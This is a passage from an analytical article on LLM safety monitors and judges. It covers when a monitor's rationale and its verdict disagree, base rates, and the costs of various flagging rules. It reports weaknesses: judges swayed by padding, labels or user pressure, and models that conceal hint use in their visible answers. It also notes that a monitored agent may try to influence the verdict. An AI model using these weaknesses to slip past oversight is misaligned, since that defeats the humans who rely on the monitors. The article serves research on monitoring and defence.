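Here d is how much higher the model scores "flag" than "clear", and T is the temperature. With d = 1.5 and T = 1, the monitor prints "flag" 82% of the time and "clear" 18% of the time, even if the rationale is the same each time. At T = 0.5, it prints "clear" only 5% of the time, and at T = 0 it always prints the higher-scoring label.

A slip of this kind provides no information about the case, so the rationale is the better guide. Slips mostly affect close calls, though. With d = 5 and a temperature of 1, the monitor would print the wrong label less than 1% of the time. The model also samples the words of the rationale, so chance can cause errors in the reasoning too.

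Pressure from the conversation can have a similar effect. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, had models answer questions and then challenged them eight times without offering new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B had answered a question about where tonsillar tissue is found, and the user asked "Are you sure?" The model again concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but told the user D.

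When Qwen first answered a question correctly and later gave in, its reasoning for the first wrong reply still reached the right answer about half the time. With reasoning switched off, the figure fell to 13–15%. GPT-4o independently read 100 of the cases where the reasoning and answer differed, and agreed with the first reader about the reasoning's conclusion in 86.

The researchers also checked which letter the model favoured immediately after its reasoning. That letter was correct in 84% of the split cases, with an average probability of 0.82. These errors were concentrated in the rounds where the user suggested a specific wrong answer, though chance could account for some of them. A monitor could face similar pressure if an agent insists in its transcript that an administrator has approved everything.

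Asking a model to reconcile its answer with its reasoning can make matters worse. Li and colleagues tried this by having the model regenerate its answer to match its reasoning. On one set of questions, this corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and spoiled 56%. The reasoning contained the user's wrong suggestion as well as the right answer, and the model often picked the wrong one. The test doesn't rule out using separate software to extract the conclusion from the reasoning.

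A monitor can also reach the right verdict after faulty reasoning if it corrects the error in the last step. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that give correct final answers after corrupted reasoning. This happened even when the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted reasoning, especially in larger models.

### Surface cues

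Irrelevant features such as length, order or a confident tone can also influence a verdict, and they often influence the rationale too. If they influenced only the verdict, the rationale would be the one to trust.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, each judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was really better. The researchers labelled the paraphrases as written by an AI or by older software, then swapped the labels or replaced them with meaningless badges. The judges ran at temperature zero, which rules out sampling noise.

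The explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same, by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Unrelated texts would score about 0.5 on this scale, so these averages are surprisingly high and their exact size probably means little. The explanations followed the labels in about 43% of cases for Mistral and in 10% or fewer for three of the other judges.

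The effect on verdicts is harder to interpret. With true labels, all the measured shift under the basic prompt was towards the option the label favoured. With swapped labels, almost none was, although a judge that simply followed labels should have shifted towards the favoured option both times. This measure also gives the direction of the shift but not its size.

The results for padding are clearer. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts under the basic prompt shifted towards that summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30–55% of the explanations echoed the cue. For example, a judge might praise the padding as useful detail. Its rationale and verdict would then agree, but both would be wrong.

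Asking the judges to consider set criteria first made the effect of padding worse. A procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge writes notes with quotations, can't edit them afterwards, and bases its scores and ranking only on them, reduced the shift to 2 points or less. When the researchers first showed swapped labels and then revealed the true ones, judges changed their verdicts 5–22% of the time under this procedure, compared with 76–85% with the basic prompt. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so small differences between judges may not be real.

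A judge misled by surface cues may still encode better information internally. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open models on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, while probes trained on their activations reached 84.6%. Always preferring the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so the probes might have learned little more than length. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

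So a model may have the information to reach the right verdict and still give the wrong one. But a probe reads activations, and the study doesn't show that the written rationale would have contained the same information. The probe's success also doesn't mean that the judge used that information. Its benefit disappeared when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, which is closer to what most monitors do. On PKU-Safe, a safety benchmark that compares pairs of answers, a probe improved agreement by 6 points, but averaging the verdicts from both answer orders was enough to gain 4 of those points.

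### What the final explanation leaves out

A model that reasons privately before it answers can produce two rationales, and they may differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examined 10,506 cases in which twelve open models followed a misleading hint. It searched the private reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
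| Private reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the private reasoning ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. In one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly worked out that the answer was A, noted that a supposed answer key listed C, and chose C. Its visible answer was just the letter. On a medical question, DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning supported one option, but it chose the one in the hint and made up a physiological explanation for it.

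In a monitor, this would hide a contradiction, because the monitor might identify a violation in its private reasoning but clear the case in both its published explanation and its verdict. Where the private reasoning and the explanation differ, the private reasoning is usually better evidence of what influenced the decision, though the 11.8% shows that it is incomplete. The exact shares are uncertain because the search counted common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in thousands of words of reasoning for other reasons. The study also included only cases where the model followed the hint.

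### Does "post-hoc" mean "ignore it"?

A rationale that didn't produce the verdict doesn't explain why the monitor gave it, so correcting an error in the rationale may not change the monitor's behaviour. The rationale may still be useful for answering other questions.

The operator, however, mostly needs to know what the agent did. "The agent used a credential nobody gave it" is true or false of the transcript, whatever caused the verdict. What matters is whether the monitor writes such sentences more often about real violations than about harmless cases. For cases that the monitor has cleared:

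odds of a violation after reading the rationale = odds before × (share of missed violations whose rationale describes one ÷ share of harmless cleared cases whose rationale does)

The formula doesn't depend on whether the rationale caused the verdict. In the earlier example, the monitor cleared 20 transcripts with violations and 98,901 harmless ones. Suppose its rationale describes a violation in 30% of the transcripts with violations and wrongly describes one in 0.5% of the harmless ones. That would flag 6 real violations and about 495 harmless transcripts. A cleared transcript whose rationale describes a violation is then about 60 times as likely to contain one as the average cleared transcript. The chance is still only 1.2%, so the rationale is a reason to review the transcript but far from proof of a violation.

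A post-hoc rationale is less useful when it agrees with the verdict than when it contradicts it. If the monitor tends to write whatever supports its decision, it will write reassuring reasoning for most cases it clears, including the ones it gets wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that written reasoning is better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

The same caution applies to over-enforcement, where the monitor flags a case but its rationale describes no violation. A reviewer can check a specific claim, such as that a password was stolen, but if the rationale contains no such claim, there may have been no violation, or the monitor may have left it out.

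## When the two disagree, which is right more often?

If a monitor can only flag or clear a case, then whenever its rationale and verdict contradict each other, exactly one of them is right. In under-enforcement, the rationale is right if the case is a real violation, and the verdict is right if it isn't. In over-enforcement, the reverse is true. So which is right more often depends on what share of under-enforcement cases are real violations, and what share of over-enforcement cases are.

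This leaves out rationales that imply neither verdict, or both. *Beg to Differ* (2025), a study of mismatches between reasoning and answers across languages, has a separate category for reasoning that ends on two options with no clear preference.

### Evidence from safety monitors

No study of safety monitors appears to report how often the reasoning or the verdict is right when the two disagree. Wang and colleagues counted under- and over-enforcement in their guards, but not how often each part was right. Jin and Chen did the same for code reviewers. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) lists "Correct Reasoning, Flawed Execution" among the ways reasoning models go wrong, but the listing alone doesn't show how common the failure is.

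Jin and Chen's error rates limit how often one model's rationale could have been right when it found fault with code the model accepted. Under the two prompts that asked for reasons, Llama 3.1 8B accepted roughly 47 buggy programs in total. About 72 of its acceptances were under-enforcement cases, meaning the rationale found fault with the code. Even if all 47 buggy programs were among those 72, the other 25 or so programs were correct, so Llama's rationale was right in at most two-thirds of these cases. Half of all the programs in the test were buggy.

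*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) compared labels with free text more directly. It tested small vision-language models on pairs of scenes, one safe and one unsafe, and collected a safety label and a free-form answer for each scene. Three AI judges, which were not shown the scene or the label, decided whether each answer flagged a risk. The label and the answer agreed on only 60% of scenes for Qwen3.5-2B and 44% for LFM2.5-VL-3B, and the label was more accurate than the answer.

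With only two possible verdicts, overall accuracy is enough to work out which half wins the disagreements:

share of disagreements the label wins = ½ + (label accuracy − text accuracy) ÷ (2 × disagreement rate)

Qwen's free-form answers flagged a risk in 55% of unsafe scenes and 45% of safe ones, so they were about 55% accurate as verdicts. It labelled both scenes correctly in 40% of pairs, so its labels were at most 70% accurate. With a disagreement rate of 40%, the label was right in more than half of the disagreements but no more than about 69%, if all these figures describe comparable scenes. However, the free-form answers were not rationales for the labels, and both models are tiny. A monitor that writes its reasons and verdict in one output could behave quite differently.

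Wang and colleagues studied a related question, whether inconsistent outputs contain more errors. They grouped their guards' outputs by consistency score, and the less consistent groups had lower F1 scores for detecting harmful content. An operator therefore has some reason to trust a contradictory output less than a consistent one.

But F1 measures only the verdict, so a lower score doesn't mean the rationale would have done better. Suppose a guard's verdicts are right 95% of the time when its rationale agrees and 70% when it doesn't. The contradiction is a useful warning, but when the two disagree, the verdict is still right 70% of the time and the rationale only 30%.

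The consistency score also covers more than contradictions. It averages two ratings from an AI evaluator, one for whether the rationale applies the safety policy correctly and one for whether the decision follows from the rationale. A guard that misapplies the policy without contradicting itself would get a low first rating, and it would probably make more mistakes. Consistency and accuracy also didn't always rise together. In the tests on harmful prompts, one version of the 3-billion-parameter guard averaged 8.53 out of 10 for consistency and had an F1 of 74.1, while another averaged 8.20 and had an F1 of 80.6.

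### How often a rationale can rescue a wrong verdict

PRIMEAPE, the benchmark of judges that compare two answers, has better data on wrong verdicts. People read 390 judge rationales, 194 of which came with verdicts that differed from the human annotator's choice. From these 194, the readers inferred the judge's wrong verdict in 168 cases (87%) and the correct one in 4 (2%). For most of the remaining 22, they answered "can't tell".

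When a judge was wrong, its rationale was usually wrong in the same way. The readers could infer the stated verdict from the rationale about equally often whether the verdict was right (85%) or wrong (87%), so a match between the two didn't indicate accuracy. Using automated measures, Mikhailov and colleagues found that the rationales for wrong verdicts shared less of the human annotators' reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the judges misjudged the answers first, then wrote both the rationale and the verdict to match. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a result consistent with this explanation, that final accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced the steps a model wrote after settling on its answer.

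An automated reader would have made the rationales look more useful. The entailment model inferred the correct verdict from 14% of the same rationales, or about 28, compared with 4 for the human reader. The human reader didn't find the correct verdict in at least 24 of the model's apparent successes.

The 2% figure is a share of all wrong verdicts, most of which had a rationale that agreed with them, so it doesn't show that the verdict is usually right when the two disagree. Working out which is right more often also requires counting the correct verdicts whose rationales pointed the wrong way.

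For example, suppose a judge gives 300 wrong verdicts and 700 correct ones, and its rationale supports the correct answer in 6 (2%) of the 300 wrong ones. If the rationale contradicts only 2 of the correct verdicts, then the rationale is right in 6 of the 8 contradictions. If it contradicts 35 of them, with the same 2%, then the verdict is right in 35 of the 41.

PRIMEAPE's published percentages allow a rough count of how often the rationale or the verdict was right when they disagreed. Readers inferred a verdict other than the stated one from 26 of the 390 rationales. The rationale was right in 4 of those cases and the verdict in between 12 and 22, depending on how the "can't tell" answers were split between correct and wrong verdicts. In any remaining cases, both were wrong, which is possible because these judges could choose A, B or a tie.

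The verdict was therefore right at least three times as often as the reasoning, even though the researchers had chosen the sample so that about half of the verdicts were wrong. This is probably the closest the literature comes to a direct answer, but it rests on 26 cases. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is also a different task from deciding whether an agent broke a rule.

Other experiments suggest that the result depends on what caused the contradiction. In Li and colleagues' study, when Qwen3-32B first gave in to user pressure and answered wrongly, its reasoning still reached the right answer about half the time, compared with 2% for PRIMEAPE's judges. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) cut models' solutions to competition maths problems at intermediate points and had the model finish from each one. On some problems, the original solution went wrong near the end, so its final answer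 was incorrect, but the most common answer across the completions was correct.

Training can favour the verdict instead. Jiang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to come with a correct answer. They give the example of a model that reasons that a man is on the right side and then answers "left". This kind of training directly rewards accurate answers but not accurate reasoning, so when the two disagree, the answer is more likely to be right.

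### Right verdict, wrong reason

A rationale can be right that a problem exists but misidentify it. Jin and Chen measured this on buggy programs that each model had correctly rejected, comparing the model's rationale for each program with the known bug. The rationales correctly described the symptom, such as wrong output or a crash, in 91–100% of cases, depending on the model and task set, but identified the type of bug in only 38–75%.

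In one case, a function for counting digits stopped its loop when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model correctly predicted that the function would return wrong counts, but attributed the error to missing logic when the fault was a wrong value. Models did best when code was missing, naming that type of bug 81% of the time. When the code contained something unnecessary, they named the wrong type 55% of the time.

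The equivalent for a monitor would be a rationale that accuses an agent of stealing a password when the agent was allowed to use the password but changed the wrong database with it. A reviewer who checked only the accusation would clear the agent, even though the rationale's implied verdict, "flag", would be right.

*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) found similar errors in guards that check images. Some rationales described the image accurately and had the correct label, but gave the wrong reason why the content was harmful or harmless. Methods that classified more accurately often gave explanations that were no better, or even worse.

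Small errors in a rationale don't necessarily undermine its conclusion either. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 reasoning traces, 24 of which contained an error but ended in the correct answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two of those 24. In one of those two, the model had to say whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, which is the wrong quantity, but the answer was correct because the frequency also falls.

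Models can also find fault where there is none. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 rationales in which a model rejected correct code. Of these, 48% claimed a logic error in broad terms, often without a testable example, and another 14% faulted the code for breaking a requirement that wasn't in the task. If a monitor's rationales contain invented faults even occasionally, these errors will be the main source of under-enforcement because there are so many harmless transcripts.

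### What happens when violations are rare

Suppose the monitor at the company with 100,000 transcripts still clears 98,901 harmless cases and misses 20 violations, but its rationales are less accurate than before. They describe a violation in 25% of the missed cases and wrongly describe one in 2% of the harmless cases it clears.

| Cleared by the monitor | Total | Rationale describes a violation |
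|---|---|---|
| Violations | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless | 98,901 | 1,978 |
| Total | 98,921 | 1,983 |

Only 5 of the 1,983 under-enforcement cases are real violations, so the verdict is right 99.75% of the time. The rationale still multiplies the odds of a violation by 12.5 (25% divided by 2%), but only from about 1 in 4,900 to about 1 in 400.

The rationale would be right in more than half of these contradictions only if it wrongly flagged fewer than 5 of the 98,901 harmless cases (0.005%), or if violations were far more common. With the same factor of 12.5, the rationale and the verdict are equally likely to be right when about 7% of cleared cases are violations.

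Benchmark results can therefore be the opposite of results on real traffic. On a test set with 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless cases, the same monitor would clear 200 violations and 990 harmless cases. Its rationale would describe a violation in 50 of the cleared violations and about 20 of the cleared harmless cases, so the rationale would be right in just over 70% of contradictions. That figure would be accurate for the benchmark, but an operator who relied on it to trust the rationale on real traffic would be wrong in almost every contradiction.

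The result is different for over-enforcement. The monitor flags 80 violations and 999 harmless cases. Suppose its rationale describes nothing wrong in 5% of those violations and 30% of those false alarms. The verdict and rationale then disagree on 4 violations and about 300 harmless cases, so the rationale is right in about 99% of the disagreements and the verdict in about 1%.

When a monitor's verdict and rationale disagree, whichever one calls the case harmless is nearly always right, because nearly all cases are harmless. Neither the verdict nor the rationale is more reliable in general. Violations may be common enough to make the harmless reading wrong more often than right if the monitor's flags are mostly correct, or if it reviews traffic already selected as suspicious.

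Knowing whether the reasoning or the verdict is right more often also doesn't settle what to do, since one missed intrusion may do more harm than hundreds of unnecessary reviews. To decide, the operator has to measure the rate of violations in each kind of contradiction.

### Measuring it on a real monitor

An operator can start by dividing the monitor's outputs into four groups: under-enforcement, over-enforcement, consistent clears and consistent flags. Human reviewers then assess a random sample from each group. The consistent outputs serve as a comparison and keep reviewers from assuming that every case is a contradiction.

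The two kinds of contradiction need to be considered separately. In the example above, the verdict is right in 1,978 of the under-enforcement cases and 4 of the over-enforcement cases. That is 87% of all contradictions, but a policy of always trusting the verdict would give the wrong answer in 99% of the over-enforcement cases.

The operator should also fix the groups before anyone labels a case. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) is a good model. It studied AI judges that check claims against evidence and sometimes pick a side when the evidence conflicts. To find out whether the judges had noticed the conflict, the researchers queried each one again in a new context, with the claim and evidence but not its earlier verdict. They defined the groups by the original verdicts and settled the procedure before the first new query, so the new answers couldn't affect which cases they counted.

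Reviewers should see the transcript and the policy, but not the verdict or the rationale, because either can bias what they find. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who read models' reasoning about moral questions reported more errors when the final verdict was wrong, even if the reasoning contained none. Similarly, someone who reads "the agent used a credential nobody gave it" before opening a transcript will probably look harder for a stolen credential.

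The reviewers' labels can also be wrong. In *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025), annotators compared AI and human grades of students' answers and sometimes preferred the AI's when the two differed. For a safety audit, a second reviewer should label at least some of the cases independently, and a third can settle disagreements. It also helps to record separately whether any violation occurred and, after that label is final, whether it was the violation described in the rationale.

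The result needs an interval as well as a percentage, because a sample can easily contain no violations even if the full set contains some. If reviewers find none in n randomly chosen cases, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Cases labelled, none a violation | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

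Thirty cases are enough to show whether the reasoning or the verdict is right more often, since a rate below 10% is well short of 50%. Estimating how many violations the contradictions contain takes far more work. If the true rate is 0.25%, as in the example, a sample of 300 has a 47% chance of containing no violations. Labelling 1,200 transcripts would take 100 hours at five minutes each, and the example has only 1,983 under-enforcement cases, so an operator who needs that much precision might as well label them all.

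Even if the reviewers find violations, the interval can be wide. Three violations in 1,200 cases would give an estimate of 0.25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.73%. Over-enforcement is often easier to measure because violations make up a larger share of flagged cases. Twelve violations in 300 cases would give a rate of 4%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 7%.

The operator can estimate the under-enforcement rate with less labelling by using the two percentages in the worked example. Nearly all cleared cases are harmless, so the 2% is very close to the share of all cleared cases with an alarming rationale, which the operator can calculate without labelling any transcripts. To estimate the 25%, the operator can plant known violations in the traffic and check what share of the missed ones have a rationale that describes the violation. If 25 of 100 missed violations do,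 the confidence interval runs from about 17% to 35%. The operator still needs to estimate how many real violations the monitor misses. Planted violations may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the rationale look more useful than it is.

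## What does it cost to act on the stricter of the two?

Acting on the stricter signal means flagging a case whenever either the verdict or the rationale points to a violation. This catches more violations than the verdict alone but also raises more false alarms. When violations are rare, there can be hundreds of extra false alarms for each extra violation caught. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed violation does compared with a false alarm.

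### Four automatic rules

A pipeline that reads both the verdict and the rationale can trust the verdict, trust the rationale, flag a case if either one alarms (the stricter-signal rule), or flag it only if both do. A rationale alarms if its implied verdict is "flag". The results depend on the verdict's recall (r), its false-positive rate (f), and four further shares:

- a: the share of missed violations whose rationale alarms
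- b: the share of harmless cleared cases whose rationale alarms
- c: the share of caught violations whose rationale finds nothing wrong
- d: the share of false alarms whose rationale finds nothing wrong

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the verdict | r | f |
| Trust the rationale | r(1 − c) + (1 − r)a | f(1 − d) + (1 − f)b |
| Flag if either alarms | r + (1 − r)a | f + (1 − f)b |
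| Flag only if both alarm | r(1 − c) | f(1 − d) |

In the company with 100,000 transcripts and 100 violations, r is 80%, f is 1%, a is 25%, b is 2%, c is 5% and d is 30%. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | Violations caught | False alarms | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the verdict | 80 | 999 | 1,079 | 7.4% |
| Trust the rationale | 81 | 2,677 | 2,758 | 2.9% |
| Flag if either alarms | 85 | 2,977 | 3,062 | 2.8% |
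| Flag only if both alarm | 76 | 699 | 775 | 9.8% |

The stricter-signal rule raises recall from 80% to 85%, but it nearly triples the number of flags.

Multiplying two detectors' miss rates gives the chance that both miss a violation only if their errors are independent. Here the product is 20% × 19%, or 3.8%. If the errors were independent, the stricter-signal rule would therefore catch 96 violations instead of 85, and the rule that requires both signals would raise 27 false alarms instead of 699.

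The assumption fails because the same model writes both the rationale and the verdict, so a misunderstanding usually affects both, as it did in PRIMEAPE. An operator therefore has to measure the rationale's errors separately for flagged and cleared cases.

### The direction of a monitor's contradictions

Compared with trusting the verdict, the stricter-signal rule changes the outcome only in under-enforcement cases. In over-enforcement cases, the verdict has already flagged the transcript, so it stays flagged regardless of the rationale. A rule that requires both signals to flag a transcript changes only the over-enforcement cases. In the example, that rule would release 300 harmless transcripts and 4 violations.

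The downside of either rule therefore depends on which way a monitor tends to contradict itself. In Jin and Chen's study of code review, GPT-4o's contradictions were mostly over-enforcement and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were mostly under-enforcement. The stricter-signal rule would have changed about 4 of GPT-4o's decisions and about 129 of Gemini's, so it would have almost no downside for GPT-4o but also almost no benefit.

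An operator can count the flags the rule would add without labelling any transcripts, because every under-enforcement case becomes a new flag. The operator first has to decide whether vague rationales count as alarms, since including them could make the number of new flags much higher.

### The break-even cost

In the example, the stricter-signal rule catches 5 more violations and raises 1,978 more false alarms. It pays only if a miss costs more than 1,978 ÷ 5, or about 396, false alarms. If each false alarm takes a reviewer five minutes, that is 33 hours of work for each extra violation. The same calculation works for any change that makes a monitor stricter:

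break-even cost of a miss, in false alarms = (rise in false-positive rate ÷ rise in recall) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

It can also rank all the rules, along with the extremes of flagging nothing and flagging everything:

| A miss costs as much as | Cheapest rule in the example |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 9 false alarms | Flag nothing |
| 9 to 75 | Flag only if both alarm |
| 75 to 396 | Trust the verdict |
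| 396 to about 6,500 | Flag if either alarms |
| More than about 6,500 | Flag everything |

Trusting the rationale is never the best option in this example. It means flagging under-enforcement cases and releasing over-enforcement cases, which makes sense only if violations are more common among the under-enforcement cases. Here they are much rarer, at about 1 in 400 compared with 1 in 76 among the over-enforcement cases.

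The figure of 396 also assumes that the software reads every rationale correctly. If it uses the checker from the earlier example, it catches 90% of contradictions but wrongly flags 5% of consistent outputs. Most cleared cases are harmless and have a reassuring rationale, so the checker would wrongly flag about 4,800 of them. The rule would then add about 6,600 false alarms and catch about 5 more violations, so to break even, a missed violation would have to be as bad as roughly 1,260 false alarms. Rule-by-rule marks would avoid most of this problem.

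Claude Code's auto mode shows the same trade-off in a deployed system. It blocks an action only if both of its passes flag it, much like the rule that requires both signals. Anthropic instructs the first pass to err on the side of blocking. The second pass removes most of the wrongful blocks but lets more overstepping actions through. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, it raises the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

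Suppose one action in a thousand oversteps. By the formula above, the first pass alone (8.5% wrongful blocks and 6.6% misses) would beat the two passes together (0.4% and 17%) only if one miss were worse than about 780 wrongful blocks. This is a rough estimate, because the one-in-a-thousand rate is invented and the difference in misses comes from only five or so of the 52 real actions.

### When violations are common or irreversible

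The break-even cost falls quickly as violations become more common. With the same monitor and 100,000 cases, the stricter-signal rule would have these effects:

| Base rate | Extra violations caught | Extra false alarms | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 1,978 | 396 false alarms |
| 1% | 50 | 1,960 | 39 |
| 10% | 500 | 1,782 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 990 | 0.4 |

When half of all cases are violations, the rule is worthwhile even if a miss is less than half as harmful as a false alarm. A base rate that high can occur outside benchmarks if another filter has already selected suspicious cases. But the harmless cases that get through such a filter probably look more suspicious than ordinary harmless ones. The monitor's rationales would then raise more false alarms than the table includes, and a miss would have to be more harmful, relative to a false alarm, to justify the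 rule.

A miss also does more harm with some actions than with others. When Anthropic graded coding sessions for harm, it gave a score of 0 to fully reversible actions such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 to irreversible harm to a whole company. An operator can limit the stricter-signal rule to actions that nobody can undo.

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 cases involve such actions, and these include 40 of the 100 violations. Applied only to those cases, the rule would catch 2 more violations and raise about 39 more false alarms. It would break even if a miss did as much harm as about 19 false alarms, and each miss in these cases would do much more harm than usual.

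False alarms may also be less disruptive if the monitor acts before the command runs. Anthropic reports that a wrongful block in auto mode requires only a single retry, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. If each retry takes one minute, the rule would cause about 20 minutes of delay for each irreversible violation it prevented.

But the delays can add up. Auto mode stops the agent and asks for the user's input after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the example's error rates applied to individual actions, a session with 700 checked actions would have about 7 wrongful blocks under the verdict alone and 21 under the stricter-signal rule. The stricter rule would then regularly interrupt long tasks that the agent could otherwise finish alone.

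There are good reasons to be strict even when the calculation is close. People discover false alarms when they review them but may never learn about a miss, so a company that counts only known errors will underestimate the harm from misses. An alarming rationale also gives the reviewer something specific to check, such as whether an agent used a colleague's password. That might take one minute instead of five, which would cut the review time for each extra violation caught from 33 hours to under 7. The monitored system may also try to influence the verdict, which is a reason not to let a reassuring verdict cancel a specific alarm.

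Anthropic has made auto mode stricter for only one type of action. According to its August 2026 announcement, the monitor should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Lowering the threshold instead

If the monitor gives a score, the operator can also catch more violations by lowering the threshold for flagging. For a fair comparison, the lower threshold should produce as many flags as the stricter-signal rule (3,062 in the example). Nearly all of those flags are false alarms, so the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 3%. The stricter-signal rule catches 25% of the violations that the verdict missed, so the lower threshold is better if it catches more than that.

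Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested whether models classify better with or without written reasoning when false alarms have to stay rare. One task was to identify unsafe prompts and replies, and the other to identify answers that a source document didn't support. The models included guards trained for these tasks, general-purpose models, and models built to reason.

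To obtain a score, the researchers let the model finish its reasoning, if any, and then measured the probability it gave to "Unsafe" as the next word. They set the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of harmless cases exceeded it. Averaged over nine safety test sets, the results for four models were:

| Model | Reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 3% | Share of misses recovered |
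|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained as a guard | Yes | 13.8% | 32.2% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained as a guard | No | 40.0% | 54.8% | 25% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 8.1% | 27.3% | 21% |
| QwQ-32B | No | 31.7% | 52.2% | 30% |
| K2-Think | Yes | 16.1% | 37.7% | 26% |
| K2-Think | No | 39.8% | 55.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | Yes | 22.3% | 43.4% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | No | 39.9% | 55.5% | 26% |

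The last column, calculated from the recall figures, shows the share of violations missed at 1% that the lower threshold would catch. It ranges from 21% to 30%, so at the invented figure of 25%, the stricter-signal rule would do about as well as the lower threshold. The real figure for the rule could be much lower. In PRIMEAPE, only 2% of the rationales for wrong verdicts pointed to the correct verdict. At that rate, the rule would probably catch none of the 20 missed violations.

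Reasoning raised the trained guard's overall accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but reduced its recall at a 1% false-positive rate by almost two-thirds. The two guards in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* showed a similar gap. Chegini and colleagues' reasoning guard, at its default threshold, caught 76.9% of unsafe cases but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones.

A model's scores cluster near 0 and 1 after reasoning, even when it is wrong. In one example, a model gave a harmless prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterward. A threshold strict enough to exclude such errors also excludes many real violations, so confidence after reasoning is a poor guide to which alarms to investigate.

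The gap in recall shrinks as the operator accepts more false alarms. At a 5% false-positive rate, the trained guard's recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without. On unsupported answers, an 8-billion-parameter detector called Lynx did worse with reasoning at a 1% false-positive rate (35.4% compared with 46.5%) but slightly better at 5% (60.5% compared with 59.0%). The best choice therefore depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

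A threshold also needs a score with enough distinct values. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, recall at 1% fell to zero on five of the nine safety test sets without reasoning and on four with reasoning. A scale from 1 to 10 is even coarser, so lowering the threshold by one point might add far more flags than the operator wanted. The probability of the label word is more precise, but not every AI company gives customers access to it.

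In the same study, an untrained Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless safety examples when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of those but wrongly flagged 63 others. Acting on the stricter verdict, by flagging an example if either run did, would produce 1,158 false alarms, compared with 390 if both runs had to flag it. The verdicts came from separate runs, so they may differ more often than a verdict and rationale in one output.

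Chegini and colleagues recommend averaging the two scores instead. Unlike acting on the stricter signal, averaging lets a confident "safe" score offset a weak alarm. At a 1% false-positive rate on questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning, 26.6% without it, and 79.2% when the two scores were averaged. On the safety tasks, averaging did about as well as the score without reasoning.

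### Monitors that are already too strict

As in AutoMonitor-Bench, asking for a rationale can make a monitor stricter before the operator applies any rule. In Jin and Chen's tests on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 58.5% when also asked for a short explanation. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. GPT-4o gave its verdict before its explanation, so the request alone changed its verdicts.

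GPT-4o caught 4 more buggy programs but wrongly rejected 53 more correct ones, or about 13 for each extra bug caught. If one program in ten were buggy, instead of half, the same change in error rates would cause about 120 wrongful rejections for each extra bug caught. When the prompt also asked for a corrected program, GPT-4o rejected 73.2% of correct programs, even though there were no more missed bugs to catch.

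Llama 3.1 8B also became much stricter when asked for an explanation, and its wrongful rejections rose from 57.3% to 86.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed, at 25.6% without an explanation and 23.2% with one. Mistral Small 3.1 became more lenient, rejecting fewer correct programs (31.1%, down from 35.9%) but accepting more buggy ones (14.6%, up from 6.7%). An operator who starts asking for rationales to apply the stricter-signal rule should therefore compare the result with the original label-only monitor, because the request for rationales and the rule may each add false alarms.

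How much text a monitor reads at once can have a similar effect. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied monitors that approve or reject an agent's planned actions before they run. They took correct plans for retail customer service and for tasks involving several apps, then made faulty versions by changing the last action to an error that the software would accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. Six models judged the correct and faulty versions separately, reading the last 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 actions.

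The retail results for two of the models were:

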